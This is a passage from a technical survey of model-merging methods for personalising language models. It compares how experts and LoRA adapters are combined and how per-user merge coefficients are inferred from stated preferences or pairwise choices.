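Here the coefficient is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.8. An expert for a more sharply curved reward needs a larger coefficient because a small departure from its optimum lowers the reward more.

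Curvature depends partly on the scale of the reward scores. If a developer multiplies a reward model's scores by four, the curvature also rises fourfold, but the ranking of answers stays the same. "Half concise, half friendly" therefore has no fixed meaning until the developer puts the two rewards on a common scale.

Setting λ equal to μ worked well in one of Rame and colleagues' experiments, on captions scored by two measures of word overlap. Choosing λ on separate data also came close to the best possible result. But this was a favourable case because the two measures are similar, and a developer can't assume that setting λ equal to μ will work as well for preferences about tone and length.

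### What breaks the conditions

Once the experts share a base model, the main dangers are long training and conflicting rewards.

Rame and colleagues doubled the training time for news summaries and captioning, and the merges still produced good fronts. They concluded that a shared starting point was the only condition needed. Later work found that long training can make merged models less accurate. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned a small language model, T5-Base, on seven tasks. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while accuracy after merging fell by at least 2.4 percentage points for every method except plain averaging. Plain averaging stayed level but was consistently worse than the other methods.

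Horoi and colleagues found that the harm was greater with LoRA adapters. They trace the harm to a small set of difficult examples that dominate the later stages of training. The experts memorise these examples, and merging then destroys most of what they memorised. A personal-preference dataset could easily contain such examples, since raters make mistakes and sometimes give ratings that don't reflect their usual preferences.

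Plain averaging also lost accuracy with newer models when the experts were trained for too long. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained LoRA experts for five domains, including mathematics and code, on three small Qwen 3.5 models. Plain averaging worked best when each expert was trained for only 25% to 75% of the time it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out data. When the experts were trained for five times as long as it took to reach that loss, plain averaging lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy on average, and as many as 45 on mathematics.

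Yet the experts had not moved into wholly separate regions. Along the line between two experts, the highest loss was never more than 0.35 above the average of the endpoints, even after the longest training. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mostly from noise specific to each expert, which plain averaging passes on to the merged model. A low barrier between experts therefore does not guarantee a good merge. In the same tests, longer training improved the results of merging methods that remove small or conflicting weight changes, so the best time to stop training depends on how the developer plans to combine the experts.

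These experiments merged experts trained for skills rather than preferences, and preference experts are often trained briefly. It still makes sense to save several checkpoints of each expert and choose the one that performs best after merging, rather than the one that scores best on its own.

Strongly opposed rewards make merging less effective even when training is short. In captioning, training on METEOR, a measure that gives credit for synonyms, lowered scores on other measures, and joint training beat merging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. Rame and colleagues saw a similar decline in image generation after they added a reward for detecting unsafe images that was inversely correlated with image quality. They suggest that opposed rewards pull the experts further apart, and that the curvatures of such rewards tend to differ more, which raises M in the bound. According to *Iterative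 Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, experts that differ too much can merge into a model that does poorly on every objective.

A library of preference experts avoids some conflicts, because nobody asks for an answer that is both concise and exhaustive. But preferences on different dimensions can also conflict. For example, an answer that includes all the background is hard to make simple enough for a young child.

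### Moving the experts: Bone Soups

A developer can try to close these gaps by changing the experts, adding something to the merge, or searching for better coefficients. Bone Soups changes the experts by training each one on a blend of rewards, which brings the merges closer to the best compromises between those rewards.

Experts trained on blends of rewards need different merging coefficients from experts trained on single rewards. Xie and colleagues put each expert's blend in a column of a matrix B and solve Bλ = μ for the coefficients, which gives λ = B⁻¹μ. If two experts have blends of 60/40 and 40/60, a user with preference weights of 0.55 and 0.45 needs coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. Using the preference weights themselves as coefficients would produce a model for weights of 0.51 and 0.49, losing most of the user's preference for the first reward over the second.

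Xie and colleagues tested this mistake. In the trade-off between factuality and completeness in long answers, the blended experts with λ = μ did worse than Rewarded Soups. On two other pairs of rewards they did slightly better, but still worse than the full method. Better experts can therefore produce a worse merge if the coefficients are wrong. The matrix corrects for the blends but not for differences in curvature, although these differences should matter less when the experts start out closer together.

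The following hypervolumes are from their experiments on Llama 2 7B. Here higher is better.

| Method | Helpful vs harmless | Helpful vs humorous | Faithful vs preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Mixing the experts' outputs | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| One model trained to follow reward levels in its prompt | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

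Mixing the experts' outputs did about as well as ordinary merging, which suggests that the experts' training limited both methods more than errors from averaging weights did. The prompted model had the highest hypervolume on summaries, but only 6 of its 11 settings were on its Pareto front, so it gave less dependable control.

The exact blend of rewards seems not to matter much. On three pairs of rewards for long answers, Xie and colleagues compared their recipe with eight randomly constructed sets of blends. Rewarded Soups did worse than all of these on every pair. This may be partly because training on a single reward was less stable. A model trained on factuality alone drifted from its starting point faster and ended with a lower factuality score than one trained on a blend.

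### Adding a part that depends on the preference: Pareto Merging

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, keep the experts as they are and add a small trainable correction to the merge. For a user with preference weights γ₁ to γₙ, each adapted matrix becomes

base weights + fixed merge of the deltas + γ₁M₁ + … + γₙMₙ

The matrices M₁ to Mₙ are low-rank, like LoRA adapters, and share most of their parameters. During training, the system draws random preferences and adjusts the correction to suit each one. A developer can then produce a model for any preference without further training. Because the correction can move the weights in new directions, the result can be a model that ordinary merging couldn't produce.

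Chen and Kwok also train with a smoothed version of the largest weighted loss, rather than a weighted sum of the losses. This objective can find compromises even where the Pareto front bends inwards, whereas a weighted sum can find only those on the convex parts.

With two image classifiers, the finished system stored 114.0 million weights, compared with 226.7 million for Rewarded Soups, which has to keep both experts. On eight image tasks, the existing method AdaMerging averaged 80.1% accuracy. Adding the correction raised this to 84.9% with equal preferences and to 85.5% when each task in turn had half of the total preference weight. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra training, not from adapting to a preference. On one task, recognising textures, accuracy was lower when that task had priority.

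The larger gains also depended on unlabelled examples. Without them, the correction improved the simplest merging method by 0.1 points with equal preferences and 1.9 with priorities. AdaMerging and its extension use the examples to train the merged classifier to be more confident, which tends to make it more accurate, but confidence is probably a much poorer guide to whether a user will like an open-ended answer. Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work.

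### Searching for coefficients: MAP

MAP keeps both the experts and the ordinary merging formula, and looks for better coefficients. The developer samples some sets of coefficients, builds the merged models and scores them on every task. A quadratic formula for each task then predicts the score from the coefficients c₁ to cₙ:

predicted score = constant + linear terms in cᵢ + terms in cᵢ² and cᵢcⱼ

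A genetic search uses these formulas to find the Pareto front without running the merged model for each candidate. Once the formulas exist, finding a mixture for another user takes very little computation.

For two tasks, Li and colleagues scored 30 merges and found a set of trade-offs between the tasks about as good as the set from a direct search over 200 merges, winning 49.8% of the comparisons. For eight tasks, they scored 250 merges and won 65.6% of the comparisons against a direct search over 1,000. The formulas predicted scores less accurately with more tasks, explaining 95% of the variation for two tasks and 87% for eight.

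Another test used 20 random sets of preferences and measured accuracy weighted by those preferences. With eight tasks, MAP scored 72.96%, while using the preferences directly as coefficients (λ = μ) scored 68.17%, which is good evidence against that shortcut. But two methods that ignored the preferences, TIES-Merging and AdaMerging++, reached 72.24% and 72.55%, so in this test reducing interference between experts helped almost as much as knowing what the user wanted.

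The main experiments again used image classifiers, although Li and colleagues also merged four Llama 3 models trained for different languages. Scoring a merge takes little compute for a classifier, but for an assistant it requires generating many answers and running every reward model on them. With n experts, each formula has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 unknown numbers, and fitting them without further assumptions requires at least as many scored merges. That minimum is 6 for two experts, 45 for eight and 465 for 29. Li and colleagues offer a version that merges models in pairs and needs less compute, but it no longer produces the full front, and the developer has to know the user's preferences before merging begins.

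## Ways of adding LoRA adapters together

The merging formula adds deltas, but a LoRA adapter stores its delta as two thin matrices, B and A. A developer can multiply each adapter's matrices and then combine the resulting deltas, or combine the B matrices and the A matrices separately before multiplying. The two orders give different models. The developer also has to choose between plain addition and a rule that drops or reweights parts of each delta.

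### Factors or products

Take two rank-1 adapters for a 2 × 2 matrix, ignoring the scaling factor s. The first has B₁ = (1, 0) as a column and A₁ = (1, 0) as a row. The second has B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 1). With coefficients of one half:

- Averaging the factors gives B = (0.5, 0.5) and A = (0.5, 0.5). Their product has 0.25 in all four positions.
- Averaging the deltas gives 0.5 in both positions on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

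Multiplying out the first version shows where the difference comes from:

(λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂) = λ₁²B₁A₁ + λ₂²B₂A₂ + λ₁λ₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The coefficients are squared, so an expert with a coefficient of 0.5 contributes only a quarter of its delta. The last bracket multiplies each expert's B by the other's A, although these matrices were not trained together.

Squaring the coefficient also removes its minus sign. Applying −1 to both factors gives (−B)(−A) = BA, so a developer who tries to subtract an adapter this way adds it instead. Applying the minus sign to B alone corrects the sign, but the mixed pairings remain. This matters for libraries like that of Liang and colleagues, which depend on subtracting one expert from its opposite.

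A further problem is that many pairs of factors have the same product. In *The GL(r) Gauge Symmetry of LoRA*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues analyse this freedom. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A give the same delta as B and A. For example, the first adapter above could also be written as B₁ = (−1, 0) and A₁ = (−1, 0). Averaging the factors of these two versions gives zero, whereas averaging their deltas returns the adapter unchanged. Karuturi and colleagues put all the adapters' factors into a standard form before averaging, and on Llama 3 8B this matched adding the full deltas.

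The loss from naive factor averaging varies. In *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) merged six Llama 3 8B adapters, each trained on a version of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Combining factors kept 71.9% of the separate adapters' accuracy, and combining deltas kept 74.6%. With eight image classifiers, the two methods kept almost the same share, 63.7% and 63.8%.

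Factor averaging keeps the merged adapter small, at rank r, whereas the sum of n deltas can have rank nr. A developer can store that sum exactly by placing the scaled B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices. For three rank-8 adapters on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this takes 196,608 numbers instead of 65,536, which is still only about 1% of the numbers in the full matrix.

If the merged adapter is still too large, singular value decomposition (SVD) can reduce its rank. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size, called the singular value. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank r, and the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. *MORE* (2026) shows how to compute this from the thin factors, so that in the three-adapter case the main decomposition is of a 24 by 24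 matrix. When Jeong and colleagues cut the merge back to the original rank, scores fell by only 0.2 points on language and 1.2 on images. But the cut can remove one adapter entirely. If the two adapters in the example have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, reducing their sum to rank 1 deletes the second.

Plain addition of deltas also lets a system store many users' mixtures in little space, because all users can share one copy of the library and each user's record needs only n coefficients.

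### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) turned adding deltas into a general method. It scales the whole sum by one coefficient, chosen on held-out examples. If each delta has its own coefficient, the coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so a user can have more of one expert without getting less of another.

Suppose three experts change four weights as follows, and the developer uses a coefficient of 0.4.

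| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Friendly | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Simple | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum × 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.24 |

The concise expert on its own raises the first weight by 0.8, but the merge raises it by 0.28. The increase is smaller partly because the coefficient scales down the concise expert's change and partly because the friendly expert lowers the same weight.

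Subtraction also works, at least for one behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic, and then subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%. Subtracting a way of writing is closer to personalisation than merging image classifiers, although nearly all users share the preference for less toxicity.

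### TIES: trim, elect, average

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trace interference to two causes. A weight may matter to one expert while the others have changed it slightly for no good reason, and averaging then dilutes the change that matters. Or two experts may need to move the same weight in opposite directions. Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each delta, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The standard recipe keeps the top 20%. Keeping half in the example leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) for concise, (−0.5, 0.7, 0, 0) for friendly and (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6) for simple.
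2. **Elect a sign.** Add up the trimmed changes to each weight and take the sign of the total. The totals are 0.7, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.6, so the signs are +, +, − and +.
3. **Average what agrees.** For each weight, average the non-zero changes that have the elected sign. This gives (0.6, 0.7, −0.6, 0.6), which the developer multiplies by a coefficient, 1 in the standard recipe.

The merged changes are now about as large as the experts' own, and the friendly expert's −0.5 has gone.

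With fully fine-tuned T5-Large models, TIES averaged 76.9% and task arithmetic 73.3%. On T5-Base, with both methods at fixed settings, task arithmetic did better, scoring 73.2% to TIES's 69.7%. Yadav and colleagues also tested small adapters, but they used (IA)³, which rescales the model's internal signals instead of adding a low-rank matrix as LoRA does.

Merging with TIES usually takes more storage than plain addition, because deleting individual entries leaves a matrix that no longer splits into thin factors. TIES also has to be rerun for every new set of coefficients.

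### DARE: drop and rescale

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, a method that randomly drops some of the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average value of each change the same.

With p = 0.5, the values that are kept are doubled. Suppose the draw keeps weights 2 and 3 for the concise expert, 1 and 2 for the friendly one, and 2 and 4 for the simple one. The deltas become (0, −0.2, −1.2, 0), (−1.0, 1.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0, 1.2). Adding them with a coefficient of 0.4 gives (−0.4, 0.56, −0.48, 0.48). The first weight now moves in the opposite direction to its change under plain addition, and another draw would give a different result.

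In a real layer each output depends on thousands of weights, so these errors mostly cancel. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes in supervised fine-tuned models, and sometimes 99%, with little loss in performance. Without rescaling, deleting even 30% or 40% did noticeable harm. The changes also have to be small, because each entry's variance is δ²p/(1 − p), which is nine times the square of the change at p = 0.9. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning kept changes within about 0.002, but continued pre-training raised them to around 0.03, and DARE then failed.

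Yu and colleagues suggest that sparse deltas interfere less. With a drop rate of p = 0.9, both experts' changes to a given weight survive only 1% of the time. But averaged over the random drops, the merged change equals the plain sum, so in a single linear layer DARE can't remove a systematic conflict between experts. It can still affect the result when combined with a rule such as TIES (as in DARE-TIES), which treats overlapping and non-overlapping changes differently.

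### Merging by singular vectors

TIES resolves sign conflicts one weight at a time, so its result depends on the coordinates in which the deltas are written. For example, the perpendicular deltas (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have opposite signs in the first weight, so TIES without trimming discards the −1, averages the second weights, and returns (2, 1.5). If the axes instead run along the two deltas, each delta is nonzero in only one coordinate. TIES then keeps both in full, which gives (1, 3) in the original coordinates, the same result as plain addition in either coordinate system.

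KnOTS, the method of *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024), chooses the coordinates from the adapters. For each layer, it:

1. places the deltas side by side and applies SVD to the whole block;
2. writes each delta as UΣVᵢᵀ, where the output directions U and sizes Σ are common to all the experts and only Vᵢ belongs to expert i;
3. merges the Vᵢ with an existing rule such as TIES;
4. multiplies the result by UΣ to get the merged delta.

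If the rule in step 3 is plain addition, UΣ factors out and the result is the same as without the decomposition. The decomposition helps only with rules that treat entries separately.

Finding the coordinates can take a lot of computation because KnOTS decomposes full-size matrices. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) works from the thin factors instead. For three rank-8 adapters on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this takes about 1,500 times fewer operations, ignoring constants, according to the complexity formulas in *PGSB* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026).

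PGSB also rotates the shared coordinates to fit the base model's weights. On eight image tasks, TIES kept 64.0% of the separate adapters' accuracy in the original coordinates, 64.5% with KnOTS, 68.3% in Core Space and 72.3% with PGSB. The adapters and the merging rule were the same throughout, so the choice of coordinates alone accounted for the gain of more than eight points. Plain addition kept 65.1%, more than TIES did in the original coordinates or with KnOTS.

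### Why LoRA adapters interfere

Merging tends to reduce the performance of LoRA adapters more than that of full fine-tunes. On the image model ViT-B/32, task arithmetic kept about 77% of the separate models' accuracy when Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned every weight, but 64% when Jeong and colleagues used LoRA.

The KnOTS study offers an explanation. It compared how the updates in different models respond to the same inputs, layer by layer, and found that the responses were similar across fully fine-tuned models but much less similar across LoRA models. A rank-16 adapter's output depends on only 16 directions of its input and can change only 16 directions of the layer's output. Adapters trained on different data probably use different directions.

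Jeong and colleagues measured the overlap with *effective rank*, which counts directions but gives less weight to weak ones. If two directions each hold half of a matrix's squared size, its effective rank is 2. If they hold 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4. When the rank-1 pieces of all the adapters were pooled, their effective rank was about 70% of the sum of the adapters' separate effective ranks, so most of the pieces were not duplicates. Treating each adapter as one block, as ordinary merging does, gave a much lower effective rank.

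A cosine near zero between two adapters' weights doesn't guarantee that they will merge well. The KnOTS study gives a small example with two networks that each multiply the input by one weight, set negative results to zero and multiply by a second weight. The first network has weights (1, 1) and responds only to positive inputs, while the second has weights (−1, 1) and responds only to negative ones. These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, but adding them gives (0, 2), a network that outputs zero for every input.

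The rank-1 pieces of an adapter also contribute unevenly. Jeong and colleagues estimated how much each task's loss changes when the coefficient of one piece changes slightly. A few pieces accounted for most of the change in loss, and which pieces mattered depended on which task had priority. Raising a single coefficient for the whole adapter therefore increases the contribution of harmful pieces along with the ones a user needs.

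### A coefficient for every direction

TARA-Merging gives each rank-1 piece its own coefficient, so six adapters of rank 16 have 96 coefficients per weight matrix instead of 6. One variant uses the adapters' own pieces, and the other uses shared directions from an SVD. Like AdaMerging, TARA trains the coefficients to make the merged model's predictions confident on unlabelled examples, but it puts most of the weight on the task that is doing worst relative to its priority.

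The table gives the accuracy that merged LoRA adapters kept in these tests, as a percentage of the separate adapters' accuracy.

| Method | Six language tasks | Eight image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 74.6 | 63.8 |
| TIES | 70.6 | 64.9 |
| DARE-TIES | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 75.2 | 68.0 |
| KnOTS with DARE-TIES | 76.5 | 63.9 |
| Iso-C, another method based on singular values | 58.1 | 73.6 |
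| AdaMerging | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| TARA-Merging, shared directions | 80.3 | 76.3 |

On language, TIES and DARE-TIES did worse than simply adding the deltas, and Iso-C did worse still. Iso-C was among the best methods for images, which is a good reason not to choose a merging method for an assistant based on image results.

TARA has the best averages but does poorly on some tasks. On MNLI, a language task with three possible answers, it kept 46.8% of the separate adapter's accuracy, compared with 67.3% for task arithmetic. TARA's result amounts to about 42% correct. On another task, SNLI, both methods were at about 38%, not far above guessing.

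In TARA, "preferences" means priorities among tasks rather than people's tastes. Its training signal, confidence, is also hard to use for an assistant. *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* points out that measuring confidence takes a lot of computation for language models because their outputs are long. The paper's method instead sets the merge weights from the geometry of each adapter's A matrix, without labels or model outputs.

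### Training adapters so that they merge

*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) restricts each adapter's directions before fine-tuning, so that an update for one task disturbs the outputs for other tasks as little as possible. Existing merging rules can then combine the adapters.

Chen and Tan (2026) propose *HiP-LoRA*, which restricts how each adapter can change the base model. They argue that the largest singular directions of the base weights support the model's general abilities, and that ordinary LoRA updates often concentrate there. Adding several such updates together can move the weights far from values that worked well. HiP-LoRA divides each update into two parts. The first adjusts the strength of the base matrix's top 32 singular directions, with a heavier penalty for those with larger singular values. The second is an ordinary low-rank update confined to the remaining directions.

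Chen and Tan trained four adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, one each for general instructions, science questions, mathematics and code, and merged them without further training. They call a merge a failure if its score on any task is below 90% of the score of the adapter trained for that task.

| Adapters and merging rule | Average drop, in points | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, plain addition | 20.2 | 62% |
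| LoRA, TIES | 13.8 | 38% |
| HiP-LoRA, plain addition | 5.4 | 6.8% |
| HiP-LoRA, TIES | 4.7 | 4.5% |

When adapters were merged by plain addition, accuracy on science questions fell from 92.3% to 32.2% for LoRA and from 94.1% to 79.1% for HiP-LoRA. Changing how the adapters were trained helped much more than changing the merging rule. Even before merging, HiP-LoRA reduced the average performance drop on tasks an adapter wasn't trained on from 12.3 points to 4.9.

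The failure rates are hard to reconcile with the scores, though. After the four-way addition, HiP-LoRA's average score was 84% of its separate score in science and 87% in mathematics. A typical merge should therefore have counted as a failure, yet the reported failure rate is 6.8%. The score drops are safer to rely on than the failure rates. The test also put plain addition at a disadvantage, because each of the four deltas had a coefficient of 1. TIES averages the changes it keeps, so some of its advantage may come from making a smaller change overall.

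The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence that changes in the base model's leading singular directions are the main cause of interference. Chen and Tan also tested PiSSA, which builds its adapters from those directions. If that explanation were right, PiSSA adapters should merge badly, but their scores fell by only 7.7 points on average, less than the 9.2 points for adapters that avoided those directions altogether.

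### Tastes instead of tasks

Nearly all of these comparisons of LoRA merges score answers as right or wrong on separate tasks. A merged classifier has to read a traffic sign in one picture and a house number in another, and because these inputs differ, the two adapters can partly avoid interfering with each other. An adapter trained for concise answers and one trained for friendly answers have to act on the same prompt and shape the same sentence. Methods that keep one adapter from interfering with how the model handles another's inputs can therefore help less.

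Adapters trained on users' tastes may also overlap more than adapters trained on different tasks. Jeong and colleagues found that task adapters mostly used separate directions, whereas Sui and colleagues found that more than half of users' adapter updates lay along 32 shared directions. Some overlap could help if users want similar things, or it could produce more direct conflicts.

Plain addition of deltas has the most in its favour here because it accepts any coefficients, including negative ones, and changes the weights smoothly as a user moves a slider. With TIES, a weight can jump. For example, suppose we merge only the concise and friendly experts, which change the first weight by 0.8 and −0.5, and scale each change by its coefficient before electing a sign. With coefficients of 0.39 and 0.61, TIES changes the weight by 0.312. With 0.38 and 0.62, the elected sign flips and the change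 is −0.31, whereas addition moves it only from 0.007 to −0.006. Across millions of weights, the flips would happen at different settings, so a user might never notice them, but none of these studies has tested this.

The sign election in TIES also works poorly for opposed preferences. A user who wants moderately formal answers may need a formal and an informal expert to partly cancel out, which TIES is designed to prevent. TIES makes more sense for preferences on different dimensions, where a sign conflict is more likely to be accidental. It may also suit experts trained for a long time, since Kozodoi and colleagues found that longer training favoured rules that remove small or conflicting changes.

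The evidence for DARE comes from supervised fine-tuning, but many preference experts are trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to check that those experts' deltas are as redundant. HiP-LoRA is attractive for a library of adapters that one developer trains from scratch, but it can't fix existing adapters, and nobody has shown that it preserves a trait as diffuse as a friendly tone.

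The closest test to combining adapters for personal taste comes from image generation, where artists combine an adapter for a subject with one for a style. *NP-LoRA* (2025) observes that a single coefficient scales the subject adapter equally inside and outside the directions that the style uses, so it can't protect the style without weakening the subject everywhere. The method instead uses SVD to find the style adapter's strongest directions and removes the subject adapter's components along them. A language model developer could do the same for a user who insists on brevity and would merely like some warmth, but would have to decide for each user which preference gives way.

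## Finding the mixture for a particular user

To use a library of experts, the developer needs to know how much weight to give each one for a particular user. The user can set the weights directly, for example with sliders. Sliders might work for three or six experts but are unlikely to work for 29. The developer can also infer the weights from a description of the user's tastes or from the user's choices between pairs of answers, or keep adjusting them as feedback arrives.

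### Stated weights and descriptions

Asking users for the weights is easy, but *LoRe* points out that people find it hard to articulate their preferences, let alone express them as numbers. Even if a user can say "70% concise, 30% friendly", those are preference weights, and the example with unequal curvatures showed that they may be the wrong merge coefficients.

Describing preferences in words is easier for the user. Shen and colleagues tested a method in which a language model reads a description of the user and a one-line definition of each reward, then divides 100 points among the rewards. The points, rescaled to add up to 1, become the merge coefficients. The user doesn't have to make any choices, but the model has to infer which rewards match the description. One of their simulated users is an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent conclusion first. It isn't obvious which of 29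 metrics for radiology summaries measures that, especially as ten of them measure similarity to a reference text.

Coefficients inferred from a simulated user's 100 choices beat those inferred from a description of the user in 59.6% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 72.0% on image captions and 58.9% on stories. The test favoured the description, because the language model read the same text that defined the simulated user. A real person's description would probably be vaguer.

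### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

Shen and colleagues' own method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), infers the coefficients from choices. The developer needs one expert for each reward and a way to score answers on every reward. The method then works as follows:

1. Score both answers in a pair on each reward. Subtract the reward's average and divide by its standard deviation, both measured on separate examples, so that a word count and a score out of 1 are on the same scale.
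2. Subtract answer B's scores from answer A's, and divide all the differences by the largest one, ignoring signs. The resulting list of numbers, d, lies between −1 and 1. It records which rewards favour A and in what proportion, but not how large the differences were overall.
3. Assume that the user has weights w₁ to w_L for the L rewards, none negative and adding up to 1, and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula:

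   P(user picks A) = σ((w₁d₁ + … + w_Ld_L)/τ)

The temperature τ describes how consistently the user follows the weights. Without it, the probability would always stay between 27% and 73%, however decisive the user was.
4. BPM sets a *prior*, the distribution of plausible weights before the user has chosen anything. It uses a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which gives every reward the same average weight, 1/L.
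5. BPM multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded choices to get the *posterior*, the distribution of plausible weights after the choices. It uses the posterior's mean as the merge coefficients.

The prior has a parameter, s, that controls how uneven a user's weights are likely to be. Shen and colleagues set it from the rewards alone, before seeing any choices. It was 0.99 for stories, which makes all mixtures about equally plausible, and 0.20 for radiology, which means that most of a user's weight probably falls on a few rewards. The temperature also has a prior, centred on 2.

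Before a user has made any choices, the posterior mean is 1/L for every expert, so they start with the uniform merge. Estimating the posterior requires random sampling on an ordinary processor, but no retraining of any language model.

An example shows how a user's choice changes the estimated weights. Suppose there are two experts, concise and friendly, and the user's weight on concision is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, all equally likely at first, with the remaining weight on friendliness. The user picks an answer that is 1 standard deviation better on concision and 0.5 worse on friendliness, so d = (1, −0.5). For a user with a weight of 0.8 on concision, the weighted difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. With τ fixed at 0.5, the probability of this choice is σ(0.7/0.5), or 0.80.

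The user then gives up 0.3 standard deviations of concision for 1.5 of friendliness. For the chosen answer, d = (−0.2, 1).

| Weight on concision | Probability of choice 1 | Plausibility after choice 1 | Probability of choice 2 | Plausibility after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The mean weight on concision rises from 0.5 to 0.57 after the first choice and falls to 0.52 after the second. If the second choice had repeated the first, the mean would have reached 0.62. BPM does the same calculation over a continuous range of weights and treats τ as unknown.

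A few choices can't determine many weights. Because the weights add up to 1, a library of 29 experts leaves 28 independent quantities to infer. Shen and colleagues prove that n choices give direct information about at most n of them, and fewer if the pairs resemble one another. After ten choices, the estimate therefore still depends mostly on the prior.

### From preference weights to coefficients

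The last step uses the inferred preference weights as merge coefficients. Shen and colleagues state that this assumes no merge in the library scores higher on a user's weighted reward than the one whose coefficients equal the user's weights. Standardising the scores removes differences in scale between rewards, but not differences in curvature.

The BPM paper's own check on captions is evidence against the assumption. The check used a persona's inferred weights to score the 21 separate experts, the uniform merge and 20 random merges. The highest scorer was always a single expert, and it outscored BPM's merge in 125 of 126 cases.

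However, a higher weighted reward did not reliably mean a better model for the persona. On radiology summaries, Shen and colleagues had the personas judge models selected by weighted reward. After 100 choices, the selected models' win rate against the uniform merge was 53.5 percentage points lower than BPM's. The two checks used different tasks, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the weighted reward only roughly reflects what the persona likes. A single expert may raise its own metric in ways nobody would want.

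For two radiology personas, Shen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a new model directly on the inferred weights. One persona preferred the new model to the merge in 59.1% of decided comparisons and the other in 48.8%, and neither result was clearly different from an even split. In these two cases, merging did nearly as well as training on the same weights.

### How the personas judged it

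The tests used 19 simulated personas, each a language model told to judge outputs as a user with described tastes would. The personas included a ward clinician who worries about omissions, a magazine editor who likes vivid prose and a children's librarian. Each persona made the choices and also judged the final models, but on different inputs. It saw every pair in both orders, and Shen and colleagues kept only the choices that were the same both times.

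After 100 choices, the personas preferred BPM's merge to the uniform merge in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on captions and 64.3% on stories. BPM was already ahead on all three tasks after 10 choices. After 500, its win rate on stories had risen to 76.1%, while its win rates on the other two tasks had changed little.

These rates leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. If each of those counts as half a win, the figures after 100 choices fall to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%. The gains remain, but the one on stories is modest. The 100 choices also include only clear ones, so a real user would have to compare more than 100 pairs to make that many.

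In the only human test, one of the researchers judged captions in two roles, as someone choosing captions for a children's picture book and as a magazine editor, making about 100 choices in each. The model fitted to the picture-book choices beat the uniform merge 44 to 8, with 48 ties, and the magazine model beat it 84 to 7, with 9 ties. In each role, the researcher also strongly preferred the model fitted to that role over the model fitted to the other. The researcher didn't know which model had written which caption, but knew the hypothesis and was acting out assumed tastes rather than their own.

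The simulated preferences were also sensitive to wording. Shen and colleagues chose six pairs of personas with contrasting tastes, and in all six, each persona preferred its own model. When they paraphrased the descriptions given to the judges, this held for only five pairs. In the sixth, the ward clinician preferred the emergency doctor's model, choosing its own in only 34.5% of decided comparisons.

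### What did better than BPM

The uniform merge is a fairly easy opponent, since a large library contains many experts that a given persona has no use for. Shen and colleagues also compared BPM with several stronger alternatives that used the same choices:

- Maximum-likelihood coefficients use the same formula for choices but no prior. They are the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.
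- Signed coefficients can be negative. Shen and colleagues adapted the estimator from Spectral Souping, described below, and limited the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to 1.
- Written principles come from a language model that reads the choices and summarises what the user seems to want. The summary then serves as a system prompt, either for the uniform merge or for the base model.
- A private adapter is a LoRA module trained with DPO on one persona's choices.

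The table gives the share of decided comparisons that BPM won after 100 and 500 choices. Below 50%, the personas preferred the alternative.

| BPM against | Radiology summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 / 88.4 | 77.1 / 78.7 | 64.3 / 76.1 |
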